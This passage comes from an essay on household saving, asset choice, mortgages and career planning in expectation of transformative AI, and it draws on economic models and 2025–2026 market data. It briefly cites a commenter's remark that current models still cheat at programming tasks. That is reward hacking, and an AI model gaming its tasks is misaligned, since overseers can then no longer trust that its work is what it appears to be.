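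The 1% figure is a little optimistic. One per cent of a world economy a hundred times larger than today's would be about $100 trillion a year, or $12,500 for each of eight billion people. That is well below American living standards, though a few more percentage points would close the gap. Timing is a bigger problem, because even at 30% growth a year, an economy takes more than 17 years to grow a hundredfold, and a family that spends $5,000 a month would use up $25,000 of savings in five months.

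Alexander agrees that savings are worth having for the transition, because people in industries that AI reaches early may have "a very bad time" before the growth arrives, and that time may last longer than they can stay solvent. He doubts only that going from a six-digit fortune to an eight-digit one would bring much besides pride.

His case also depends on the rich, or the state, staying generous. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that once people without capital have no leverage, any support they get from donors or governments is charity. He also suspects that the public's appetite for a generous welfare state is shrinking. Comfort may not be enough, either. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario that treats a permanent underclass, rich by 2026 standards, as acceptable in exchange for a wonderful future. In that scenario, the wealthy end up in control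 because people can trade their claims on outer space for assets on Earth. The rules could forbid those trades, but a larger savings account would not stop the wealthy from gaining control.

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti makes a different argument against the race for wealth. Borretti pictures an automated economy as a pyramid, with machines doing all the work at the base, the state holding the weapons at the top, and a thin layer of shareholders in between whom neither needs. Seizing companies hurts a government today because managers and investors stop making an effort, but AI would keep working for the new owner. In a serious war, Borretti expects the state to take the shares, with nobody able to stop it. Officials would then hand their own decisions to AI, because waiting for humans to think would mean losing to a faster state.

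Wealth has failed to protect its owners before. When the general Sulla took power in Rome in 82 BC, he published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill. The state sold the estates of those listed, which made owners of large estates more tempting targets.

*On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights are entries in government databases that last only as long as someone powerful enforces them. It says a superintelligent AI that had humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived, and one that didn't would have no reason to respect property at all. Alexander replied in the comments that developers might well succeed in making AI that follows its published instructions, much as a good remote worker would. Companies, officials and courts could then carry on as before, and money could keep its value partly because nobody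 would have time to replace it. Another commenter doubted that developers would succeed, since today's models still cheat at programming tasks.

These arguments are stronger against relying on a fortune than against saving a few years' expenses. In Borretti's account, shareholders lose their property only after machines have taken over the work, so a family that lost its wages could live on its savings for some time before anyone seized its shares. Small savers wouldn't be safe, because an index fund (a fund that holds shares in a whole market) owns part of the same factories that a wartime government would want. But a government that still faced voters would have some reason to compensate them, and could do so cheaply.

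Laine accepted that labour-replacing AI raises the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years, but wrote that he would be sad if a reader took a job in quantitative finance as a result, and slightly sad if someone gave up an ambitious project on AI to build up risk-free capital at Anthropic. He reasoned that people may never again have such a chance to shape what happens. The formula leaves out the loss of that chance, because u measures only what money does for the saver.

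There is still a case for saving to cover a hard transition. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, recommends building up significant savings as a buffer against a collapse in wages, and prefers preparations that would still be useful if AGI came late. Many workers are worried too, although their worry doesn't show how large the danger is. In an October survey by the pensions company TIAA, 40% of respondents, and 51% of those in Generation Z, considered AI at work a threat to their retirement plans, according to Cameron in *Why Gen Z’s wealth-building future could be threatened by AI*.

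### If everyone saves to get ahead

Saving to be richer than other people has a further problem, which is that they can do it too. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to replace all human work on some unknown date. When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The total amount of labour stays the same, but AI now does all of it, and each household receives the income from a share of AI labour that depends on how rich it was that day:

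share of household i = (kᵢ / K)^λ ÷ average of (k / K)^λ across all households

Here kᵢ is the household's capital, K is the average household's capital, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly a household's share depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, everyone gets the same share. If λ is 1, a household with twice as much capital as its neighbour gets twice as much AI labour. It gets four times as much if λ is 2, and sixteen times as much if λ is 4.

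A household can enlarge its share only by saving more than others do. But the households in the model are identical, so they all save more by the same amount, k / K stays at 1 for everyone, and each gets the share it would have had anyway. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which each household does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had agreed to save less.

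The contest also drives up interest rates. Capital now earns its ordinary return and also counts towards a share of AI labour. A loan to someone else doesn't count, so nobody will lend unless the interest makes up for this. The extra interest grows with λ and with the chance that AI arrives soon. The table gives interest rates in the model's first year under two forecasts of when AI will arrive. One is from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and the other, which puts more weight on the near future, is from the forecasting site Metaculus.

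| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Sharing AI labour in proportion to wealth raises the one-year rate from about 3% to between 10 and 16%. Giving wealth even more weight raises the rate only slightly further.

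These figures depend on restrictive assumptions: every household starts equally rich and believes the same forecast, AI replaces all work at once, and nobody can create more AI labour by investing in it. Households at first save about 80% of economic output, which Maresca admits is extreme. Real savers don't hold such beliefs with much confidence, or nobody would offer a 30-year mortgage at an ordinary rate.

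A family that saves more today might get ahead, because most of its neighbours aren't competing. Money it sets aside to cover lost wages will buy the same groceries however much the neighbours have saved, unless they bid up the price of something scarce, such as land.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models this more cautious kind of saving, when households can't fully insure against losing income. In the model, automation leaves the economy with less consumption and less capital than it would have had otherwise if many workers are exposed, retraining goes badly, equipment becomes obsolete quickly and a few people own the gains. Both rise if productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader. The paper's evidence puts the present economy near the boundary between these cases, so households can't count on general growth to replace their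 own reserves.

### What one household's savings would cover

Suppose a household earns $80,000 a year after tax, spends $64,000 and saves $16,000. It already has $120,000 in index funds. Its spending includes about $19,300 a year in payments on a $300,000 mortgage, fixed at 5% over 30 years.

If its investments earn 5% a year after inflation, the $120,000 grows to about $153,000 in five years. The yearly savings, invested at the end of each year, add about $88,000. Cutting its spending to $56,000 and saving $24,000 a year would raise that $88,000 to about $133,000.

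| Saved each year | Total after five years | Years of spending covered | Yearly return at 5% | Yearly return at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $242,000 | 3.8 | $12,000 | $48,000 |
| $24,000 | $286,000 | 5.1 | $14,000 | $57,000 |

The thriftier household has only 18% more money, but that money lasts 35% longer because the household has also learned to live on less.

Neither sum replaces a lifetime of wages at ordinary returns. To live on a 5% return without touching the capital, a household that spends $64,000 a year needs $1.28 million, which would take this household about 26 years to save. If it saved $24,000 a year and needed only $56,000 to live on, it would take 20 years. Someone who expects AI to take their job within ten years can't rely on either plan.

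With returns of 20%, the thriftier household could just about live on its investment income for good, before tax. The other would fall about $16,000 short each year and run out of money in under eight years. A 20% return is not safe to count on, though, because it depends on machines making capital far more productive, and if that happens, the owners of the best machines might keep most of the gains.

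Savings can cover a partial loss of pay much more easily. If the household's pay halved to $40,000, it would need only $24,000 a year from savings, and $242,000 would last ten years even with no further growth. Ordinary savings are best suited to a slow decline in wages, like the one the telephone operators suffered, provided wages eventually stop falling.

Varghese argues in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* that cheaper services matter less than what happens to a person's pay and biggest bills. If everything except the mortgage halved in price, the household would still need about $42,000 a year, and its $242,000 would last 5.8 years rather than 3.8. Falling share prices could more than cancel that gain. After a 40% drop, the same savings would be worth $145,000 and would last only 2.3 years at today's prices. What to own and whether to pay off the mortgage are separate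 decisions.

### Rules of thumb

*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* (Denkenberger, 2025) offers the simplest rule, which is to multiply the amount you would normally save by your estimate of the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you plan to retire. Someone who puts that probability at 40% would save 40% of the normal amount. The reasoning is that savings are nearly useless if AI either kills everyone or makes everyone rich. Denkenberger's early calculations suggested saving somewhat more than the rule implies, and he makes an exception for people whose jobs AI may soon take over.

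That exception applies in many of the cases the rule covers, because a household that expects labour-replacing AI before retirement also has, for the same reason, a higher chance of losing its pay. It makes sense to save less for a comfortable old age in the 2050s, but not for the years between the last wage and whatever replaces it.

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* leans further towards spending. Its first suggestion is to take the family trip to Italy now, because the money will add less to life in 2040 if AI goes well and nothing if it goes badly. It also suggests that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar today than after 2050.

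In the discussion of *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, one reader objected that $1,000 in the stock market might turn into $1 million by 2040, and that whoever owned shares when growth took off might own part of the cosmos for billions of years. The author replied that this would require an oddly exact amount of inequality, with power concentrated enough to shut out billions of people but not so concentrated that the very richest could take the small shareholders' portion as well. The author therefore thought it very unlikely that having $300,000 rather than $100,000 at that moment would measurably change anyone's share of resources beyond the solar system.

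They disagree partly about what people want. Someone who only wants to live well has little use for half a galaxy, so u falls almost to zero once they are comfortable. Someone who wants to fund good works on a vast scale may value the last dollar nearly as much as the first. The two agreed about ordinary retirement, however, and the author endorsed keeping an emergency fund. The author added that most readers don't have time to save enough to live on for the rest of their lives.

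Here is what different saving rates would mean for the example household after five years. All the figures assume the same 5% return, and that the household spends whatever it doesn't save.

| Approach | Saved each year | Total after five years | Years of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend all new income | $0 | $153,000 | 1.9 |
| Denkenberger's rule at 40% | $6,400 | $189,000 | 2.6 |
| Carry on as now | $16,000 | $242,000 | 3.8 |
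| Save half as much again | $24,000 | $286,000 | 5.1 |

It may be more useful to start from the gap that savings have to fill. The yearly gap is the household's essential spending minus any pay and public support that would probably continue. Multiplying that by the number of years before the household's situation is likely to improve gives the amount to save. If the example household could get by on $45,000 a year, expected $15,000 a year in benefits and part-time pay, and wanted to cover six years, it would need $180,000. At its present rate of saving, it would reach that in a little over two and a half years. The weak point is the number of years, which nobody can estimate well because it depends on how quickly governments respond.

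### How each mistake plays out

A household that saves too much gives up things it can't have later. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* contrasts time with grandparents, who may not live to benefit from better medicine, with a hike in the Andes, which can wait. In the discussion *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person who feared the worst was still saving for retirement but also spending more freely and throwing more parties. A heavy saver may also stay in a well-paid job that does nothing to improve the outcome, as Laine feared.

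Public support can penalise savers too. If a government pays only people with few assets, a family with $286,000 might have to spend most of it before qualifying. American means tests generally ignore retirement accounts but count ordinary ones, as a contributor to *No one in my org puts money in their pension* points out. But withdrawing retirement money early usually costs a 10% penalty, which a family that has lost its wages may have to pay.

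Saving too little does the most harm if AI is late or disappointing. Someone who stopped saving at 35 because they expected abundance by 45 could reach 65 with a small pension and no time to build it up. The other danger is that the household quickly loses its jobs to AI while the rest of the economy has barely changed. Benefits would still be designed for people who can find new work within months, and the family might have to sell shares in a falling market or take the first job on offer, however bad.

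Saving too much is easier to correct than saving too little. If the example household saves $24,000 a year and nothing dramatic happens, it has given up $40,000 of spending over five years, but it still has that money, with interest, and can spend it or save less afterwards. If it saves $6,400 a year and all its pay stops in the sixth year, it has about two and a half years to find another income. This is a good reason to build up a few years' cover first, but a much weaker reason to keep adding to it after that.

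## Choosing what to own and what to owe

No single asset is a good hedge in every future. If a household has five years' expenses saved, all in shares, and those shares fall 40% in the month its pay stops, the savings will cover only three years.

### What each asset covers

| Asset | When it pays | Who can buy it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad index fund | Companies in general profit from automation | Anyone with an investment or pension account | The biggest gains go to private firms, or prices are low when the owner has to sell |
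| AI and chip shares | The gains go to AI firms and suppliers that already trade publicly | The same people | Competition cuts profits, a newcomer wins, or the price already allows for the gains |
| Private AI firms | The gains go to firms that haven't yet listed | Mostly founders, early staff and large investors | Many young firms fail, and their shares are hard to sell |
| Land | Machines are plentiful, and space or energy runs short | Anyone who can afford a plot or a property fund | The shortage comes decades late, or the state taxes land heavily |
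| A home to live in | The family can stay and needs no rent | People who can pay or borrow enough | Its price falls when jobs leave the area |
| Cash and short-term bonds | AI disappoints, or shares crash when the owner needs money | Almost anyone | Inflation erodes them, and they miss any boom |
| Long-term bonds | Growth slows and interest rates fall | Almost anyone | Interest rates or inflation rise |

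Guessing which companies will win is hard, and the owner of an index fund doesn't have to do it. In *We need a standard set of community advice*, an online discussion from about 2021, one investor had put roughly $10,000 into Google, Microsoft and Facebook, in proportion to the number of papers each had published at two AI conferences. Another participant thought a start-up called Vicarious AI was doing more relevant work than anyone else. Google is one of the three leaders in 2026, but ordinary investors could not buy shares in the other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, at the time of the discussion.

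Buying shares in chip makers avoids part of this guess, because they supply many competing developers. Participants in the same discussion suggested ASML and TSMC, but pointed out that a conflict between China and Taiwan could ruin an investment in TSMC.

Even the winning developer may not make its shareholders rich. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish note in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that the developer might promise to give away profits above some threshold, or a government might nationalise it.

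Land could become far more valuable if AI can replace workers but nothing can replace land, which Chow and colleagues call highly uncertain. *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at about 5%, with few signs that it is rising. Trammell and Patel think the share could approach 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but that may take a long time. Land is also easy to tax because its owners can't move it abroad.

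The best hedge also depends on what someone already has. One participant in the 2021 discussion argued that people who had built their careers around AI should bet against it, so that they would have something if it disappointed. A translator has the opposite problem and could lose work if AI succeeds. An employee of a chip maker who also holds its shares could lose salary and savings in the same slump.

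### What AI shares cost as a hedge

People who fear that AI will take their income have a reason to buy AI shares, and their demand raises the price. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models this with a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity that has a small chance of happening each year. When it happens, total output rises by half but the typical household's share of consumption halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75).

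At the start, AI companies pay 15% of all dividends. The leap gives them a fifth of the other companies' 85% as well, which brings their share to 32%. Total dividends grow 1.5-fold along with output, so the two kinds of share do very differently:

- AI shares' dividends grow by a factor of 0.32 × 1.5 / 0.15 = 3.2.
- Other shares' dividends grow by a factor of 0.68 × 1.5 / 0.85 = 1.2.

Chen also assumes that people value an extra dollar about three times as much after their consumption has fallen by a quarter, so they will pay a lot for a share that does well when that happens. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, an investor pays $26.50 for each dollar of AI companies' yearly dividends and $13.30 for each dollar of other companies' dividends.

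AI shares lose much of their advantage if they cost twice as much as other shares per dollar of dividend. If a dollar spent on other shares buys one unit of dividends, which grows to 1.2 after the leap, a dollar spent on AI shares buys half a unit, which grows to 1.6. The AI shares still pay a third more after the leap, but at equal prices they would pay nearly three times as much. If they cost more than about 2.7 times as much per dollar of dividend, they would pay less than other shares even after the leap.

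The next table applies Chen's prices to $100 of shares. The whole-market column mixes 15% AI dividends with 85% other dividends, as an index fund would.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares: yearly dividends before and after | Whole market: before and after | Other shares: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9.62, then $30.77 | $10.11, then $15.17 | $10.20, then $12.24 |
| 0.5% | $6.45, then $20.65 | $8.50, then $12.76 | $9.01, then $10.81 |
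| 1% | $3.77, then $12.08 | $6.54, then $9.82 | $7.52, then $9.02 |

AI shares are a bargain as a hedge when few investors take the danger seriously, but much less of one once most do. In the bottom row, their owner also gives up over 40% of an index fund's income each year that the leap doesn't come. Real shares pay far smaller dividends than these, so the comparisons are more useful than the dollar amounts.

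In Chen's model, the risk of extinction also lowers the price of the hedge. If a fifth of singularities killed everyone, AI shares would cost $20.50 per dollar of dividend, because people would survive to collect dividends in fewer futures. Government payments to people who lose income would make AI shares cheaper too, since households would need less protection. Someone who bought the shares at a high price could therefore lose money when a generous public scheme was announced, although the scheme itself would help them.

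AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, supplied an outline and a set of tests, wrote the preface and most of an appendix, and corrected a few errors by hand. Chen reports that the agents' tests missed one mistake in Proposition 3, which concerns when households would block AI development. The proposition is wrong as written because Chen's outline should have left extinction risk out of that part. The share prices don't depend on it, and readers can check the $13.30 figure by putting the numbers into the formula.

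It is harder to tell whether investors behave this way. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, which is consistent with demand for a hedge. But ordinary optimism about technology profits would have the same effect, and part of the gap comes from faster earnings growth.

### Who can buy the AI developers

Households in Chen's model can't fully protect themselves because founders and early investors hold stakes that the public can't buy. At the end of 2025, Trammell and Patel similarly complained that the sultan of Oman could invest in xAI but an American's retirement account could not do so directly. They expected the problem to get worse, arguing that if a few people owned nearly everything, most companies wouldn't bother to list their shares just to reach "everyone else's nickels".

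In 2026 some of the largest companies went public anyway. Anthropic began trading on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company*, 2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion, passing the $75 billion that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). OpenAI confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially to go public but left the timing open (Barmann, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*, 2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, has traded publicly for years.

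Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for ordinary investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Those who received shares paid the offering price of $83 each. Everyone else had to buy on the market, where trading opened at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). If the price fell back to $83, someone who bought at the opening price would lose about a quarter of their money.

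The public was also able to invest only after most of the early growth. For someone who bought in at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to make a tenfold gain, Anthropic would have to be worth $15 trillion. Early investors made their first tenfold gain when the company was far smaller. Listing also doesn't benefit the four in ten Americans who own no shares, unless a public fund buys some for them.

A share may entitle its owner to part of a company's profits without giving any real say in how the company uses its power. Fortune described Anthropic's arrangements in "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk..." (October 2026). Under the filing of 26 October, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold one special share through a company of their own, and it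 carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so someone who bought every other share could still be outvoted on those matters.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though an amendment can change it.

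Under this structure, trustees without shares may be more willing than ordinary investors to give up profit for safety, and a hostile buyer can't take over the company by buying its stock. But public shareholders can't force the board to pay dividends or stop the founders from making a decision that shareholders consider dangerous. Anthropic shares may therefore protect their owner against falling wages if the company does well, but they give almost no protection against concentrated control.

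### Why growth can lower the price of shares and bonds

Chow and colleagues show why an AI boom might not raise the price of everything except labour. If people expect to be much richer in fifteen years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can demand higher interest. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. Either belief should raise real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation.

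A higher interest rate makes any future payment worth less today. Take a bond that pays $5 a year and returns $100 at the end. It is worth $100 when interest rates are 5%. If rates rise to 10%, a buyer can get twice as much interest elsewhere and will pay less for it:

| Time until the bond repays | Value at 5% | Value at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $100 | $95 |
| 10 years | $100 | $69 |
| 30 years | $100 | $53 |

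An owner of the 30-year bond who can wait still receives every payment, but one who has lost a job and has to sell loses almost half the money. Inflation-linked bonds protect against rising prices, but they also lose value when real interest rates rise.

Shares are less predictable because growth raises profits as well as interest rates. Suppose a share pays a dividend of $1 next year, which then grows at a rate g for ever. With an interest rate r, the share is worth

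price = 1 / (r − g)

If expected growth rises from 2% to 4% and the interest rate rises from 7% to 11%, a share's price falls from $20 to about $14. If the same change in growth raises the interest rate only from 4% to 5%, the price doubles from $50 to $100. The outcome depends on how willing people are to spend little now and a lot later. If they strongly prefer steady spending, interest rates have to rise a lot before anyone will lend, which makes share prices fall.

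Economists disagree about which case is more realistic. Chow and colleagues cite an estimate, based on mortgage borrowing, that implies share prices would fall sharply on news of faster growth, but researchers who study asset prices often assume the opposite.

Falling prices don't hurt every shareholder equally. Trammell and Patel expect the dividends from an index fund to rise under full automation even if its price drops. A family with enough shares to live on the dividends could ignore the price. The example household, with $120,000 in index funds, would have to sell shares to buy food, so it could lose money even while dividends rose.

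### What bond markets showed in 2025 and 2026

Investors' reactions to AI news don't clearly support the simple theory. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around the dates of 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the interest rates that buyers earn, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

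These falls in yields are unlikely to be due to chance, since randomly chosen dates in the same years rarely produced falls as large. They were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner, and yields showed no significant change around the other 13. Neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of the chip maker Nvidia showed a clear pattern.

At face value, investors responded to better AI by expecting slower consumption growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Andrews and Farboodi find the implied changes in expectations surprisingly large and consider other explanations. AI might enrich shareholders while the buyers of safe bonds expect to earn less and so save more. The rich might save and lend out much of their gains, or faster growth might make government debt safer.

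The data can't show which explanation is right. Andrews and Farboodi mention later work by Björkegren, which found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. This is consistent with investors expecting closed models to concentrate the gains and open ones to spread them, but doesn't prove it.

By early October 2026 the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5.34%, the highest since 2002. Analysts at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through its effect on growth expectations, and a larger share to inflation and government deficits (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026).

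AI companies' borrowing also has some effect on interest rates. AMRO, an Asian economic research organisation, found that the ten-year US Treasury yield rose by about 0.04 percentage points more on days when five large technology companies announced new bonds than on other days, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, those companies issued about $160 billion of dollar debt, a fifth of what the US government raised in long-term bonds. Competitive saving, as modelled by Maresca, could also push interest rates up.

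In October, AI shares fell sharply and investors rushed into government bonds. The ten-year yield fell to 5.10% on 15 October despite two reports of high inflation (Yardeni, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, 2026). But Brooks (*How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, 2026) found that another fall in AI shares in early November had essentially no effect on long-term yields, and blamed government deficits for the rise in yields. By 12 November yields were climbing again because investors feared that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates to fight inflation (MarketWatch, *The bond market now has an even bigger fear*, 2026).

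Government bonds protected their owners in one AI scare but gave them much less protection in the next. These yields are all far below what investors would demand if they expected the economy to grow by 30% a year, which is Chow and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI. Either most investors don't expect such growth, or other factors are holding yields down. The evidence is too mixed to justify betting a household's emergency savings on interest rates rising or falling.

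### Whether fixed-rate debt helps

Rising interest rates can hurt lenders but help people who have already borrowed at a fixed rate. Todd includes long-term, fixed-rate debt among the things that may pay off in an AI boom. An earlier forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested that people who expected transformative AI soon could borrow while real interest rates were low.

The example household owes $300,000 over 30 years at 5%, which costs $1,610 a month. To find what those payments are worth at another interest rate, divide each one by the growth that money would have earned by its due date, then add up the results. The shortcut is

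value = monthly payment × [1 − (1 + i)^−360] / i

where i is the monthly interest rate. At 5% a year, the 360 payments are worth $300,000. If rates rise to 10% straight after the household borrows, they are worth about $184,000. Someone with $184,000 in new loans paying 10% could use the income and repayments to make every mortgage payment, so the burden of the debt has fallen by $116,000.

The household gets this gain only if it has money to invest at 10%. Its house will probably also have lost value, because a buyer who can afford $1,610 a month could have borrowed $300,000 at 5% but can borrow only $184,000 at 10%. The fixed-rate loan may therefore do no more than offset the fall in the house's price.

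A variable-rate loan has the opposite effect. If the rate on the same $300,000 rose to 10%, the monthly payment would increase from $1,610 to $2,633. In many countries, mortgage rates are fixed for only a few years, so borrowers there can't count on a long-term fixed rate as a hedge.

Suppose the household loses its pay soon after it borrows. It still owes the bank $1,610 every month. If the family can live on $45,000 a year including the mortgage, its $120,000 lasts about 2.7 years, or 1.6 years if shares have fallen 40%. After that it misses payments and the bank can take the house. The family then loses the loan and, with it, the $116,000 gain. Selling the house first would also lose the gain, because the family would have to repay the outstanding balance, still about $291,000 after two years.

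Using the savings to pay down the mortgage would not solve this problem. A $120,000 repayment would usually shorten the loan from 30 years to about 12.6 but not lower the next monthly payment.

| Use of the $120,000 | If rates rise to 10% and pay continues | If pay stops soon |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it in cash | Could earn about $12,000 a year while the mortgage still costs 5% | Covers about 2.7 years |
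| Keep it in shares | May gain or lose, depending on profits and prices | Covers about 2.7 years, or 1.6 after a 40% fall |
| Pay down the mortgage | Saves 5% interest but gives up the chance to earn 10% | Covers nothing, and the bank still wants $1,610 a month |

A household with enough savings to clear the whole debt has a better reason to do so, since it would need about $19,300 less every year. For other households, fixed-rate debt is a useful hedge only if they have enough accessible money to keep up the payments. Borrowing more to buy AI shares would increase the risk, because a slump in AI could cut the value of the shares without reducing the debt.

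### Trying to own a share of the future

Trammell and Patel have different advice for anyone who wants a noticeable share of the world's future wealth, for themselves, their heirs or a cause they support. They recommend accumulating capital as early as possible and starting or investing in private AI companies whose value lies in their technology. They also recommend taking unusually large risks and preferring assets that can move abroad and don't quickly run short of natural resources, in case a tax or other shock hits one country.

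If a family with $120,000 and an investor with $1.2 billion earn the same return and save at the same rate, the investor will always be 10,000 times richer. Only a much higher return could close the gap, and investments that offer one usually fail. Trammell and Patel warn that people who make such investments will "probably go bust", but see no other way for them to catch up.

A simple gamble shows why most such people would lose. Each year, an investment has an even chance of multiplying by 2.5 or losing 80% of its value. The average yearly gain is 35%, but one good year and one bad year together turn $10,000 into $5,000 (10,000 × 2.5 × 0.2). The table compares someone who keeps everything in the gamble for ten years with someone who puts in 29% of their wealth each year and holds the rest in cash.

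| Starting with $10,000 | Everything in the gamble | 29% in the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | $201,000 | $26,400 |
| Result with five good years and five bad | $312 | $16,300 |
| Chance of ending with more than $10,000 | 17% | 62% |

A few enormous winners account for the high average in the first column, while most people lose nearly everything. The 29% comes from the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to risk for the fastest long-run growth. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone had the same opportunities and saved at the same rate, people who invested roughly by this rule would eventually own almost everything. They advise anyone who becomes very rich to switch to the Kelly rule, save almost all their income, and make it hard for themselves and their heirs to spend the fortune.

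The advice suits someone who would rather have a small chance of enormous wealth than a good chance of modest security. A household that needs to replace lost wages has the opposite aim, and ending up with $312 would be a disaster for it.

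## Preparing in work, residence and access to AI

After five years at its present rate of saving, the example household would have $242,000. One more year of work would bring in $80,000 after tax, more than those savings would earn in five years at 5%. How long they can keep earning therefore matters a great deal for most people below retirement age. Where they live, whose AI they depend on and what they keep in the house also matter, though mostly in other futures.

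### Which skills might last

In the Future of Life Institute's *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, advised workers to get either as close to AI or as far from it as possible. Workers who build or use AI become more valuable as it improves, while those who do what machines do badly may be doing the scarce tasks that Jones and Tonetti describe.

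80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* suggests learning skills that are valuable today and pass at least two of four tests:

- AI finds the work hard to learn.
- Developing or using AI requires it.
- People would buy far more of the result if it were cheaper or better.
- Other workers need a long time to learn it.

Developers train AI partly by having it attempt problems and grading its answers. This works well for maths and coding because a computer can check an answer at once, but nobody can grade a decision to found a company until years later. Physical work in unpredictable places is also hard for AI to learn, because the internet has plenty of text but no comparable record of how people move.

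Plumbing passes the first test, but 80,000 Hours still advises most people against retraining as plumbers, because plumbing starts from lower pay than many office jobs and does less well on the other tests. People who are already plumbers have good reason to stay in the trade. Electricians who specialise in data centres do better, and in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, electricians earn 37% more than the national average. This advice is for people who want to earn as much as they can before full automation.

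The third test explains why automation can help an occupation before destroying it. Cash machines cut the average number of clerks in an American bank branch from 21 to 13. Total employment would still rise if banks opened at least 62% more branches, and it did rise for two decades. Clerks spent their time talking to customers instead of counting money. Then online banking removed the need for many branches. Cheaper tax returns would help accountants less, because customers will still file only one a year.

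Wages in general could follow the same path. 80,000 Hours describes a model by Epoch AI in which AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them in the early 2030s. Wages rise tenfold until about 2037, then crash to zero. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising instead. Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth, but a worker can respond to both by moving towards whatever is scarce and saving part of the extra pay.

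Manual jobs may be safe from automation for years rather than for a lifetime. Todd told the Future of Life Institute that industrial products typically become about 20% cheaper each time production doubles. Ten doublings would raise production from a million robots a year to a billion and cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $10,700. Todd thinks the world's car factories could make roughly a billion robots a year if they switched to making them, and that running one might eventually cost 20 cents an hour. Before then, many people might do physical work under an AI's direction.

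Long courses are riskier than they used to be. A student who starts eight years of medical training in 2027 will finish in 2035. Doctors have some protection because their profession controls who may practise and patients may want a person to be responsible, but a shorter course leaves more time to change direction.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest warning concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100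 at the start).

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment is flat or rising where they use it for help. Young workers have lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge that can be written in a textbook, and experienced workers have gained in those that depend on practice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research in which the apparent effect weakens considerably after adjusting for remote work, though the payroll gap remains after a similar adjustment. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports a different objection from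 Iscenko and Millet, who found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT.

French evidence shows a similar pattern to the payroll data, but a weaker one. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. But total employment at companies that use AI heavily has not differed significantly from employment elsewhere, and fewer contracts are ending.

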